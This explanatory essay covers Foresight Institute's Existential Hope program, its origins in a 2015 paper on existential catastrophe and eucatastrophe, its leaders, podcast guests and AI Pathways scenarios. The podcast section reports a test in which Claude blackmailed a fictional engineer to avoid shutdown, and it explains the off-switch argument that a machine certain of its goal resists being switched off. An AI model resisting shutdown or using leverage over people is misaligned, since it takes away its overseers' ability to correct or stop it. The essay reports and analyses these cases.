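# Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program and its leaders, Allison Duettmann and Beatrice Erkers

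## The 2015 paper, the program and the people who lead it

Existential Hope is a program of the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that Christine Peterson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded in 1986. The program asks scientists, technologists and the public to picture good futures with advanced technology, above all artificial intelligence, and to work out how to reach them. It runs a podcast, a newsletter, a free online course, contests and workshops, and has produced AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios for 2035. Beatrice Erkers directs the program. Allison Duettmann, who created its website, existentialhope.com, ran the institute until October 2026 and now sits on its board.

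According to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*, much of today's attention goes to threats, and the program exists to help people coordinate on something better. Its name comes from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a four-page technical report by Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They were trying to define a kind of disaster, and they discuss hope only in the fourth of five sections, as the mirror image of that definition.

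### From extinction to expected value

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. The simplest definition of such a catastrophe is extinction, an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord like this definition for its clarity and recommend the phrase "extinction risk" wherever it is adequate, but they describe a case where it gives the wrong answer. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, uses mass surveillance to stop any rebellion and lasts for thousands of years. Then a supervolcano throws up so much ash that nobody can farm for decades, and the last people die. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe was the eruption rather than the takeover. But the takeover did most of the damage, because once the regime was secure, something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

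Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, uses a wider definition that includes both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. Under this definition the catastrophe happens at the takeover, which seems right. But the definition is hard to apply if the regime leaves people a slight chance of ever getting free. If the takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out the sort of event that people who worry about existential risk want to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent, so the takeover was not an existential catastrophe after all. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees.

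So Cotton-Barratt and Ord turn to expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. "Value" means whatever we care about, which leaves open what makes a future good. They have objective probabilities in mind, rather than anyone's opinion of the odds.

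The paper contains no numbers, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a permanent regime is worth 0, and the chance of freedom is 80%. The expected value of the future is then 80. If a regime seizes power and the chance of ending up free drops to 5%, the expected value drops to 5. This loss of about 94% makes the takeover an existential catastrophe, even though escape is still possible. If the remaining chance of escape later disappears, the expected value falls from 5 to 0. This is a second existential catastrophe even though the loss is only 5 points, because it removes all the expected value that was left. If people instead overthrow the regime and restore the 80% chance of freedom, the expected value rises from 5 to 80.

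Cotton-Barratt and Ord call that last kind of event an existential eucatastrophe, meaning an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of many fairy tales, joining the Greek prefix for "good" to "catastrophe" in its old sense of a sudden turn. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe. In the invented example, if overthrowing the regime is the only way out and leads back to an expected value of 80, the people living under the regime have an existential hope of 6.25%, because 6.25% of 80 is 5.

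Their real examples predate humanity. The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and perhaps multicellular life and intelligence were too, to the extent that none of these was inevitable. More generally, they count any successful passage through a "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for an improbable step on the way to an advanced civilization.

They also note that the new word may be redundant, because Bostrom compares the future with the best we could reach, and by that standard failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is already a catastrophe. They reply that we find it easier to reason about events than about non-events. If life could have arisen on a planet but never did, it would be strange to speak of a catastrophe that went on for billions of years while nothing happened.

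### Greaves on the usefulness of eucatastrophe

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the fullest examination of the idea in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). She accepts eucatastrophe as the mirror image of existential catastrophe and defines it more exactly, as an event that raises expected value by an amount comparable to or greater than the existing expected value of humanity's future. She adds the industrial revolution to the past candidates and says future ones might include space settlement, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI.

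Greaves is noncommittal about how useful the concept will be. Making a eucatastrophe more likely could be extraordinarily valuable, but only if some eucatastrophe is plausible in the first place and people can influence its chances without giving up too much. She calls this question "somewhat open."

Greaves is more critical of the one link Cotton-Barratt and Ord made between their ideas and practice. They had suggested that some people reduce existential risk by averting specific threats, while others increase existential hope by steering toward a world that is well prepared for whatever comes. Greaves finds the second connection "obscure", because if what comes is more danger, general preparation is an indirect way of reducing existential risk. The objection is a good one, and it applies to any project that treats building resilience as a way to increase existential hope.

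Greaves also gives a small model in which the two aims coincide. In it, the future with some outcome S is far better than the future without it, and even the future without S is far better than immediate extinction. S is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, so the current expected value lies between the values of the two futures and is not close to either. It rises by a sizable fraction if S happens and falls by a sizable fraction if S fails, which makes S an existential eucatastrophe and its failure an existential catastrophe. Anyone who makes S more likely therefore reduces existential risk and increases existential hope at the same time.

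The equivalence does not always hold. When S is already almost certain, its arrival changes little but its failure would still be terrible, so the situation carries risk but hardly any hope in the technical sense. When S is very unlikely, the reverse is true. Some failures are also not events. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but never founding one would not be, and calling that a catastrophe is unnatural.

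The case where S is almost certain has an odd consequence. In the earlier example, expected value stood at 80 before the regime took power. Making freedom certain would have raised it to 100, but a gain of one quarter is too small to be a eucatastrophe by Greaves's standard. So the people in the free world had almost no existential hope, while their descendants under the dictatorship had a 6.25% chance of it. Existential hope requires a wide gap between the future one can expect and the best future within reach, so somebody who already thinks a wonderful future is likely can have little of it.

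### A probability becomes an outlook

Foresight uses the phrase to mean a belief rather than a chance. *What if the future could actually be good?*, the Foresight Institute piece that introduces the program's newsletter, describes existential hope as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes rather than just survives. That belief can grow even if the chance of such a future doesn't change.

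Greaves has a thought experiment about catastrophe in which a dictatorship has made its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. Then the public finds out. Greaves is inclined to treat the discovery as evidence of a catastrophe, not as a second one, because the prospects were already hopeless. The same reasoning applies to good news. A talk that makes its audience more cheerful adds nothing to existential hope, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined it, unless it leads someone to improve the odds of a good future.

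Foresight's newsletter introduction presents great outcomes as possible but not guaranteed, and as dependent on what people choose to study and work on. Duettmann drew the same connection in 2018, when she called for "intelligent optimism" and added that it needed "action items and tools that spark action" (quoted in Moore 2018, which recommends her website). On this view, hope leads people to act, and their actions make great outcomes more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote only that a label for the concept might help others judge which courses to pursue. Whether hopeful people do more, and whether what they do is useful, are questions of psychology and track record that a definition can't settle.

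The name makes it easy to pass from one meaning to the other. Outside the small literature on existential risk, "existential" suggests existentialism, with its angst and dread. Someone who has never heard of the 2015 paper will probably take existential hope to be a mood, the opposite of existential despair, and miss the claim about expected value. Duettmann's early website encouraged this reading. One of its pages, which Moore singles out, was titled "Existential Angst & Existential Hope" and collected key texts of existentialist philosophy.

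Specialists have their own difficulty with the word "existential." Greaves notes that one might object to calling a permanent dictatorship an "existential" catastrophe, since it is not obvious that anything has ceased to exist. She has some sympathy with this objection but keeps the word for continuity. She also suggests a defense, which is that perhaps a flourishing future is the thing whose existence is at stake. That reading would fit Foresight's use of "existential hope" well.

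### From a reading list to a program

The website began as a place to find things to read. When SXSW published a speaker profile of Allison Duettmann, she was coordinating Foresight's technical programs and researching how to reduce existential risks, especially those from AI. She also kept a collaborative index of readings, podcasts, organizations and people that could inspire optimism about the long term, meant for anyone who wanted to improve the world but did not know where to start. By August 2018, when Moore wrote about the site for Clearer Thinking, existentialhope.com consisted of Google Docs arranged by topic. Anyone could comment on them, and each listed things to read and listen to, along with suggested actions.

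In 2021 Foresight built a program around the idea. It announced opening keynotes by Ord and Duettmann, to be held online on February 25. Ord was to speak about *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, and Duettmann about how to coordinate toward flourishing futures. Foresight's podcast archive has a recording of Ord with the same title as the 2015 paper, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. The announcement also invited people to join an Existential Hope group of scientists, philosophers, activists and artists, which met every fourth Thursday. People joined by becoming senior associates of the institute.

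The website was "long dormant", according to a member of the team that was redesigning it. They made the comment in the thread *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. By then the website held many things that people had said gave them hope, from art to research papers, but the arrangement was not very inviting. The team wanted to sort this material, map the future's dangers and promise, and turn the website into a hub for the field's main projects and organizations. The commenter was motivated by a view that effective altruists put great effort into identifying threats, but very few offer guidance on what to aim for instead.

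The program took that complaint to the people it concerned at a workshop Foresight held on February 27, 2023, alongside a large effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. The announcement, *Existential Hope Day*, listed speakers including Ord, Peterson and Hanson, whose great filter idea Cotton-Barratt and Ord had borrowed. Participants wrote six hopeful scenarios, which Erkers later read aloud in *Existential Hope Special* (2023), an episode of Foresight's podcast.

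Since then the program has turned toward a general audience. According to Foresight Institute's newsletter archive, the online course went live on April 1, 2025, and the Existential Hope podcast moved to its own home that June. The program's newsletter has more than 17,000 subscribers, according to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*. The program also supports seven fellows a year, all early-career scientists or entrepreneurs. Existential Hope is one of seven themes, alongside molecular manufacturing and secure AI, at Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2026*, the institute's fortieth-anniversary gathering. These facts show the program's reach and its standing inside Foresight, but not whether it has improved anyone's chances of a good future.

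### Duettmann and Erkers

Duettmann joined Foresight in 2015, the year Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper came out. She studied at the London School of Economics, where she took a master's degree in philosophy and public policy and concentrated on philosophical questions about AI. As president and chief executive, she led the institute's grants, fellowships, events and prizes in fields from longevity research to space. According to an earlier edition of Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann*, she also helped start the institute's AI safety grants and its prizes for computer security and longevity.

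Both of Duettmann's books are about cooperation. She edited *Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy* with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and wrote *Gaming the Future*, on technologies for what its authors call intelligent voluntary cooperation, with Peterson and Mark S. Miller. Cooperation is also a theme of the program. Her 2021 keynote had "coordinating" in its title, and Foresight still describes the program's aim as coordination toward flourishing futures. Seen this way, a hopeful vision mainly gives many people a shared target, which is a more practical reason for wanting one than comfort.

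Foresight Institute's current profile of Allison Duettmann gives October 2026 as the end of her time as president and chief executive and lists her as a director, meaning a member of the board. Foresight also credits her there with having "developed the Existential Hope concept", which is fair if it refers to the outlook and the website. The concept in the strict sense comes from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, as Foresight acknowledged when it introduced Ord in 2021.

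Erkers studied comparative literature and then the history of science and ideas at Uppsala University in Sweden. According to an earlier edition of Foresight Institute's *Beatrice Erkers*, she has a background in publishing and worked in communications for several years, at a publishing house and at Foresight. She considered a doctorate but decided against it because she wanted her work to have more of a positive impact on the world, according to the summary of a podcast interview, *Beatrice Erkers Describes Her Work at the Foresight Institute*.

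In 2023 Erkers was both Foresight's chief of operations and manager of the Existential Hope program. Karolina Eklöw, who has worked with the institute since 2025, has since taken over operations, according to Foresight Institute's *Karolina Eklöw*. Erkers is now program director and co-hosts the podcast. Foresight Institute's *Beatrice Erkers* also describes her as co-founder of the program, which is compatible with Duettmann having started the website alone. The program is small. In June 2026, only one other person on the staff list in Foresight Institute's *About*, the communications specialist Martina Pepiciello, had Existential Hope in her job title.

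Erkers stayed close to the 2015 paper in at least one talk, given in 2024 at EAGxVirtual, an online effective altruism conference. According to Foresight Institute's *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024), she discussed how positive trajectory change, meaning a lasting improvement in the course of the future, can complement the reduction of existential risk. Her claim is about outcomes and only indirectly about mood. But "complement" may overstate the difference between the two, because under Greaves's model, working for a good outcome and working to prevent its failure are often the same work when the outcome is neither almost certain nor almost impossible.

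### Money from the Future of Life Institute

The program's main funder on record is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. FLI's *Foresight Institute* (2026), a grant notice dated July 17, 2026, lists $485,000 for expanding Existential Hope. FLI wants "compelling, actionable visions" that can guide the development of beneficial technology, and more people from around the world to help create them.

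It is unclear how much of an earlier, larger grant went to the program. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023), published on July 5, records $1,000,000 for Foresight. The project summary begins with the institute's general purpose, then presents Existential Hope as the project that serves it, meant to bring together a global community of "future-positive" organizations. The website's redesign team had a similar aim.

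FLI funds the program and also made the online course with Foresight. Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* lists Anthony Aguirre of FLI among the guest lecturers. Foresight also listed Aguirre and Duettmann as contributors when it launched the AI Pathways scenarios. Because FLI has a stake in the success of the program, the course and the scenarios, its support is weak evidence that they work.

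## The podcast and the program's case for optimism about AI

Duettmann and Erkers make most of their public case on the Existential Hope Podcast, which they co-host. Each episode is a conversation with a scientist, founder or philosopher about a good future with advanced technology. Foresight used to release these conversations on its general podcast, alongside recorded conference talks. The separate show began in June 2025, and Foresight Institute's *Podcasts* now calls it "our podcast".

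Foresight's lists of recent episodes include 32 conversations. Nine came out between early December 2025 and early April 2026, according to Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast*, and most lasted between 45 and 70 minutes. The size of the program's newsletter list doesn't show how many people listen to the podcast.

The subjects range from nuclear energy to choosing politicians by lottery, but AI comes up most often. Guests usually finish by describing the future they hope for, the technology they most wish existed and the best advice they ever received.

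### Russell, Tang and Diamandis on AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has warned about the technology for years. His episode of The Existential Hope Podcast opens with the idea that ours could be the first generation to hand civilization to AIs instead of to its children. Russell wants AI whose only goal is to further human interests and which starts out uncertain about what those interests are. This uncertainty matters because people are bad at stating what they want, as Quanta Magazine (2020) explained. For example, someone might say that a self-driving car should avoid collisions, but a car could meet that goal by never leaving the garage.

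In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues worked out why uncertainty could make a machine safer. As an invented example, suppose a robot has a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead proposes the plan and lets the owner switch it off, an owner who knows whether the plan is good will allow a good one and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. A robot designed to serve its owner's preferences therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

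That reason disappears if the robot is certain the plan is good, and it weakens if the owner often makes mistakes. Building a machine that really has this goal is another problem. Today's leading models learn from huge amounts of text and from rewards for good answers, which is not the method Russell proposes. His optimism is about a design, so someone could share it fully and still think the current course of AI is dangerous.

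Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discussed on the podcast how ordinary citizens dealt with deepfake scams. In other talks, Tang has described advertisements on Facebook and YouTube that showed a fake Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, offering investment advice. Retired engineers and shopkeepers lost large sums, while the platforms earned money every time an advertisement appeared. But Taiwanese people value their free internet, and Tang says they would not accept censorship as the answer.

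So in March 2024 the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers to ask what to do. From the volunteers it chose 447 people who matched the population in traits such as gender, occupation and place of residence, Tang says, and they talked online in groups of ten. Tang has said both that "thousands" volunteered and that "dozens" did, but dozens would be too few to choose 447 people from. Later that year Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that makes platforms identify their advertisers.

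The program's title for the episode says that citizens "fixed" the crisis. Showing that the assembly did this would require separating its effect from that of the law, the police and the platforms' own measures. Still, Tang describes something people actually did, with a procedure others can copy, which makes it better evidence for hope than any scenario. But people could see this harm and complain about it while it was happening, whereas an AI that escapes human control might not leave time for an assembly.

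Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs large prize competitions, thinks AI systems learn how to behave from dystopian science fiction. In Foresight Institute's *Peter Diamandis on How AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood*, his example is that Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and that researchers at the company traced the behavior to its training data. (The blackmail took place in a test, and the engineer was fictional.) Diamandis's remedy is the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million prize for optimistic science fiction, which would give future models better stories to learn from. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Google is among the prize's backers. Google builds AI, so it benefits if audiences like AI.

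Diamandis's diagnosis may be partly right, but the prize may not do much to solve the problem. A few dozen films would add very little to the text that models train on, and a developer who wants a model to read about well-behaved AI can write such stories and put them into the training data directly. Russell's work also points to another cause, which better stories would not remove. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has never read about a fictional villain, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

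Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher who appeared in December 2025, also thinks it matters that AI learns from human culture. He argued that an advanced intelligence would probably find killing humans "mean". This prediction requires the AI to care whether an act is mean, because a system can know that people consider an act mean and do it anyway, as many people do. Critch also argued that the best preparation for AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the full range of human cognitive work) is to build helpful products now.

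### How hard the hosts press

The Existential Hope Podcast's *AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood* lists the chapters of the Diamandis conversation. One is a good skeptical question about what he would measure in ten years to know that the prize had worked. Another is on how to "counter the anti-tech narrative", and no chapter heading concerns the dangers of AI. The program also offered to connect entrants in the competition with Foresight's scientists, so Duettmann and Erkers were supporting the prize as well as asking about it.

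They discussed risk more with other guests. Thorsten Zander thinks devices that read brain signals could teach AI what people value, and his episode has a chapter on how social networks could use the same signals to manipulate political opinions. Taylor Dee Hawkins, who campaigns for governments to plan for the long term, talked about what happens when long-term thinking goes wrong and about the sharpest criticisms of her work. On the older podcast, the hosts interviewed Duettmann's co-editor Roman Yampolskiy. He holds that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely but is optimistic about narrow AI in fields such as health, according to Foresight Institute's notes on the episode.

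### What Duettmann and Erkers believe about the danger

Duettmann presents hope as an answer to despair about risk, not as a reason to worry less. Her 2018 call for "intelligent optimism" opposed "fatalism in the face of doomsday", and she said good futures were within reach "if we reach for them". Moore reported that the website she was introducing had a page on nuclear war, runaway AI and other threats, which listed organizations working to prevent them. She later gave a lecture for the program's course, *On Existential Hope & Existential Risk*. According to its description, the program was created to collect good scenarios so that more people would commit to them, and to map the challenges on the way.

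At the turn of 2025, Erkers and Duettmann interviewed each other for the podcast about working from hope instead of fear. Erkers had called positive trajectory change a complement to reducing existential risk in her 2024 talk. The program goes a little further on its website, complaining that threats get most of the attention, which implies that some of it should go elsewhere. Because attention and money are limited, the two aims can compete for them even when they don't conflict in principle.

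The fuller argument, pieced together from what the program and its leaders have said over the years, is that most attention goes to threats, but people can't build a future they can't imagine. A shared, plausible picture of a good future also helps people coordinate, so creating such pictures makes a good future more likely.

Films about AI probably focus mostly on threats, and perhaps people who work on existential risk do too. This is much less true of the companies that build AI, which talk constantly about cures and abundance. In The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, a podcast interview, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that an executive who says AI will do your job next year is giving a command in the form of a forecast. If people believe it, they buy the product and reorganize their companies, which makes the forecast come true. This supports the program's belief that pictures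 of the future change what people do. It also suggests that the people with the most money and the largest audiences have the most influence over which picture prevails.

The claim about imagination is too strong. Nobody imagined the origin of life in advance, and nobody planned the industrial revolution, yet philosophers give both as examples of eucatastrophe. Diamandis points to the submarine and the smartphone as inventions that science fiction foresaw. To know whether the stories helped, we would also have to count the predictions that failed, such as flying cars, and the inventions no novelist predicted. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that people who want to steer a technology need some idea of where they want it to go.

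Hawkins offers evidence that pictures of the future help people coordinate. She says that people who disagree about today's politics give very similar answers when asked what they want for their communities in 50 years. They may agree only because the question leaves out who pays. Almost everyone wants clean air and good schools in the long run, but people disagree about who should pay for them now. Hawkins's experience in Australia fits that explanation, because her organization won support from several parties by making the economic case for long-term policy rather than the moral one.

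### What psychologists have found

The last step, from picturing a good future to making one more likely, is partly psychological. Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University, has studied a version of this step for decades. She distinguishes between expecting something good, which means judging that it will probably happen, and having pleasant daydreams about it.

In *Expectation, Fantasy, and Weight Loss* (1991), Oettingen and Thomas Wadden followed 25 obese women through a weight-loss program. Before it began, the women said how likely they were to succeed and completed short stories about situations such as meeting a friend after the program. After a year, the women who expected to succeed had lost about 26 pounds more than those who didn't. But women whose stories contained the most positive fantasies had lost about 24 pounds less than women with more negative ones. Oettingen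 and Doris Mayer found the same pattern in 2002 among graduates looking for work. Two years later, those with more positive fantasies had applied for fewer jobs, received fewer offers and earned less.

Those studies can't show what caused what, since people who daydream a lot may differ in other ways. In the four experiments in *Positive Fantasies about Idealized Futures Sap Energy* (2011), Heather Kappes and Oettingen therefore assigned people to different kinds of fantasy. People who imagined an ideal future had less energy afterward, by measures including blood pressure, than people who questioned the ideal or imagined a negative or neutral future. In the last experiment, the drop in energy accounted for how little people got done over the following week.

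Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which you picture the good outcome and then the main obstacle to it. Guoxia Wang and colleagues (2021) combined 21 studies, with 15,907 participants, that paired this exercise with an if-then plan for dealing with the obstacle. People who did both came closer to their goals by an average of about a third of a standard deviation, a modest but useful effect. On its own, though, contrasting makes people try harder when they expect to succeed and give up when they don't. For someone who thinks an AI disaster is almost certain, it might confirm the despair that Duettmann hopes to cure.

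All of this concerns personal goals, but a good future for humanity is a shared goal. *Functions of Utopia* (2018), by Julian Fernando and colleagues, comes closer to the program's own claim. It reports that people became more willing to criticize their society and try to change it after being prompted to think about an ideal one. The paper's final study suggests that this effect came from comparing the ideal with the present, which agrees with Oettingen. But the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they did it.

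People can become more supportive of a cause without working harder for it. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of motivating people about climate change on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy by 2.6%. Gloomy facts raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, so fear worked better for this than any hopeful method. None of the 11 methods increased effort on a tedious task that got real trees planted, and several reduced it.

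This evidence suggests that the program's questions about obstacles are more useful than its requests for visions alone, though nobody has measured how the podcast affects its listeners. Ending an episode by asking guests to describe their ideal future resembles the kind of imagining that led Oettingen's subjects to put in less effort, while asking Diamandis how he would know that his prize had failed resembles the kind that helps.

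### If survival is only half of the problem

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research nonprofit Forethought, makes a case for the program that holds whether or not people feel optimistic. In *Better Futures* (2025), he argues that the expected value of the future is roughly S × F, where S is the chance that humanity survives and F is how good the future is if it does. Suppose S is 80% and F is, on average, only 10% of the best possible. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

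After also considering how neglected and tractable each problem is, MacAskill concludes that improving the future is of comparable priority to making sure there is one. Like Erkers, he describes the two kinds of work as complementary. They aren't always equally urgent, though, because the formula multiplies any gain in F by S. If the chance of surviving AI were 20%, an improvement to the future would be worth a quarter of what it is worth at 80%, so this argument for hope is weaker for people who think an AI catastrophe is more likely.

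The second essay in the series argues that on most plausible moral views only a narrow range of futures counts as mostly great, and that even common-sense utopias miss almost all of their potential. Later essays argue that society is unlikely to reach that range by default. If this is right, a vision of clean energy, long lives and friendly AI might win everyone's agreement and still lead them to work toward the wrong future. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote the second essay, is a fellow of the program and discussed aiming higher than survival on its podcast.

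SJ Beard, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, distrusts targets altogether. Beard's book *Existential Hope* (2025) shares the program's name. In an episode released in February 2026, Beard argued that aiming for a "happy ever after" might be dangerous, and that improving the world one generation at a time is less likely to backfire. For decisions about AI, Beard would rely on people's ordinary sense of the right thing to do, and on a broad mix of people instead of a few experts. Beard also thinks an AI with compassion and curiosity about human values may be safer than one with a rigid list of rules, which is close to Russell's view.

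Beard and MacAskill can't both be fully right. If great futures are rare, steady improvement may bring us to a pleasant future from which further progress is hard. But if we don't know what a great future looks like, choosing one now and organizing society around it could easily lock in a mistake. Beard's version of hope depends less on elaborate scenarios and is easier to reconcile with doubt about what people a century from now will want.

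### The charge of wishful thinking

The obvious objection to this optimism is that hopeful people believe what they would like to be true. The anthropologist Beth Singler (2019) gives the objection a sharper form, although she doesn't aim it at Foresight. She studied existential hope and despair as stories people tell about AI, among transhumanists and in talk of an AI apocalypse. In her reading, hope and despair have a good deal in common, including an interest in a coming event that will change everything. Gloomy and cheerful forecasts may both appeal to people for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

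Foresight says its outlook is "not just wishful thinking" because it rests on what science, technology and human effort can achieve. Examples in the program's newsletter include removing carbon from the air and preventing the illnesses of old age. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, argued similarly on the podcast in January 2026 for what he calls "solutionism", an optimism that admits the risks and works to solve them.

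This answers people who think a good future is impossible, but not those who think it is possible but unlikely. Most people who fear advanced AI, including Yampolskiy, already agree that it could cure diseases. They doubt that anyone will keep control of it, and progress on carbon removal has no bearing on that. Russell's proposal at least addresses their doubt. So does an episode on AI systems that run laboratory experiments, if listeners notice how quickly people are handing that work over to AI.

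## AI Pathways: two scenarios for 2035

AI Pathways, which Erkers and Linda Petrini published in August 2025, is the program's fullest description of a future in which people keep control of advanced AI. It presents two scenarios for 2035. In one, people build powerful AI tools and put off building AGI. In the other, they follow d/acc (decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power.

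When Foresight Institute launched the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, it complained that most debate about the future of AI concerns AGI, short timelines or centralized control. People often mention Tool AI and d/acc as alternatives but rarely work out what either would involve in practice, and Petrini and Erkers wanted to supply that detail.

They interviewed people who work on AI safety, economics, governance and decentralized systems, then revised their drafts over several rounds of comments. Each scenario lists 13 contributors. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the 2015 paper from which the program takes its name, advised on Tool AI, as did the economist Anton Korinek and researchers from Anthropic, Google and DeepMind. The d/acc list includes Duettmann, Peterson and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and coined the term d/acc. Two people from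 FLI, which funds the program, also contributed, Anthony Aguirre to Tool AI and Emilia Javorsky to d/acc. Aguirre and Buterin are leading advocates of the paths they advised on, so the scenarios are a better guide to what supporters hope for than to what informed opponents would say.

In a shorter announcement, Foresight Institute called the scenarios "not predictions or endorsements" but starting points for critique. This is reasonable, because people can still get useful ideas from working through an unlikely future. But Petrini and Erkers present both futures as plausible under certain conditions, so readers can ask how likely those conditions are and whether they would lead to the benefits.

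### A future built on tools

The term "Tool AI" is older than today's chatbots. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization. His example was Google Maps, which plans a route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, raised several objections, including that people can easily judge a route but may be unable to check a plan from a system that solves much harder problems. Following its advice could then be almost as risky as letting it act.

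Petrini and Erkers use the term "Tool AI" loosely. In Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, the project's home page, it means advanced systems that people can control, often narrow in scope, which speed up progress "without replacing human judgment". Erkers compared it to Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", which would be a web of specialized AIs in place of one general agent, in The Cognitive Revolution's *My Positive Vision for the AI Future, from the Existential Hope Podcast*, her interview with the AI commentator Nathan Labenz. Labenz gave the example of programs that play superhuman chess or predict how proteins fold, which may surprise us with a move or a shape but can't do anything else.

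Aguirre (2023, revised March 2025) argues more specifically in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A chess program plays brilliantly and a self-driving car acts by itself, but each does only one task. To prevent the combination, Aguirre would cap the computing power that developers may use.

The scenario rests on the idea that people want particular things from AGI, such as new medicines, and that more limited systems could supply many of them. Aguirre argues much the same in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. Labenz gave the example of MIT scientists who used purpose-built models to generate huge numbers of candidate antibiotics and simulate which ones would attack their target. Several worked against resistant bacteria.

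The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also has a scenario, called "Plateau", in which AI settles into narrow uses because it hits technical limits. In the Foresight scenario, people choose to limit AI, which is harder to bring about. Erkers told Labenz that the world is not on this path. She thought the most likely way onto it was through the law and insurance, because insurers may not want to cover systems that are too opaque or that nobody is liable for.

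Even in this future, many people could lose their income. Petrini and Erkers therefore include capital dividend funds. These national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. They are right not to assume that tools protect wages. If one accountant with good tools can do the work of ten, the other nine may lose their jobs even though no agent has replaced them.

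Petrini and Erkers describe the dividends as "universal basic capital". Epoch AI, a research group, uses that term for a policy in which the government gives people assets of their own, and distinguishes it from a sovereign wealth fund, which the government owns. By that standard, the scenario's funds look more like sovereign wealth funds. The difference affects power as well as money, because citizens with their own shares could vote on how a company behaves, while those who only receive a dividend depend on whoever runs the fund. Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed an AI sovereign wealth fund in the United States (Fortune, 2026).

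### What the experts preferred

Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, "at least for the near term". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found this very interesting because it contrasted with their own survey there, in which only one of 39 votes went to a ban on AI agents. The option also had little support on LessWrong, a related discussion site. The reader acknowledged that a temporary ban might have received more support.

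Erkers replied that people did see Tool AI as a great solution, but mostly as an interim one. She thought they liked it because humanity could still develop AGI later, after it has absorbed the tools and prepared itself. She said people might have reacted very differently if she and Petrini had described Tool AI as "locked in forever".

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The survey asked people to choose a position on a long scale of policies, from severe restrictions to subsidies for superintelligence. Someone who wanted to halt AI development would not have picked a ban on agents but might well have welcomed one. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, the LessWrong version, also had separate options for banning large training runs and for banning a certain level of autonomous code writing. Petrini and Erkers were counting on insurers more than on a ban. On the other hand, they chose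 the experts themselves, and an expert can prefer a future without expecting it to happen.

If Tool AI is an interim stage, someone has to decide when society is ready to leave it. In her reply, Erkers doesn't say who. Without an answer, the stage will probably end as soon as a company finds it profitable to end it.

### Why tools turn into agents

*Tool AI*, a page on the Island Problem website, objects that tools that wait for approval are slower than agents that don't, so competition rewards whoever removes the wait. It adds that the same pressure pushes narrow systems to become more general. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that agents can also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to try next and learn from the result.

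Labenz gave examples of this pressure. The MIT scientists ran their specialized models themselves, but a group at Stanford gave a problem to an AI that created other AI agents to run the specialized models. The agents designed treatments for new strains of the COVID virus, and people wrote only 1 or 2% of the text involved. Labenz also described a coding agent from the company Replit that builds an application, tests it in a browser as a user would and fixes what doesn't work.

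According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, coding agents then took over quickly in early 2026, as the forecasting group AI Futures Project had predicted. Within a year of the scenario's publication, the world had moved further away from it.

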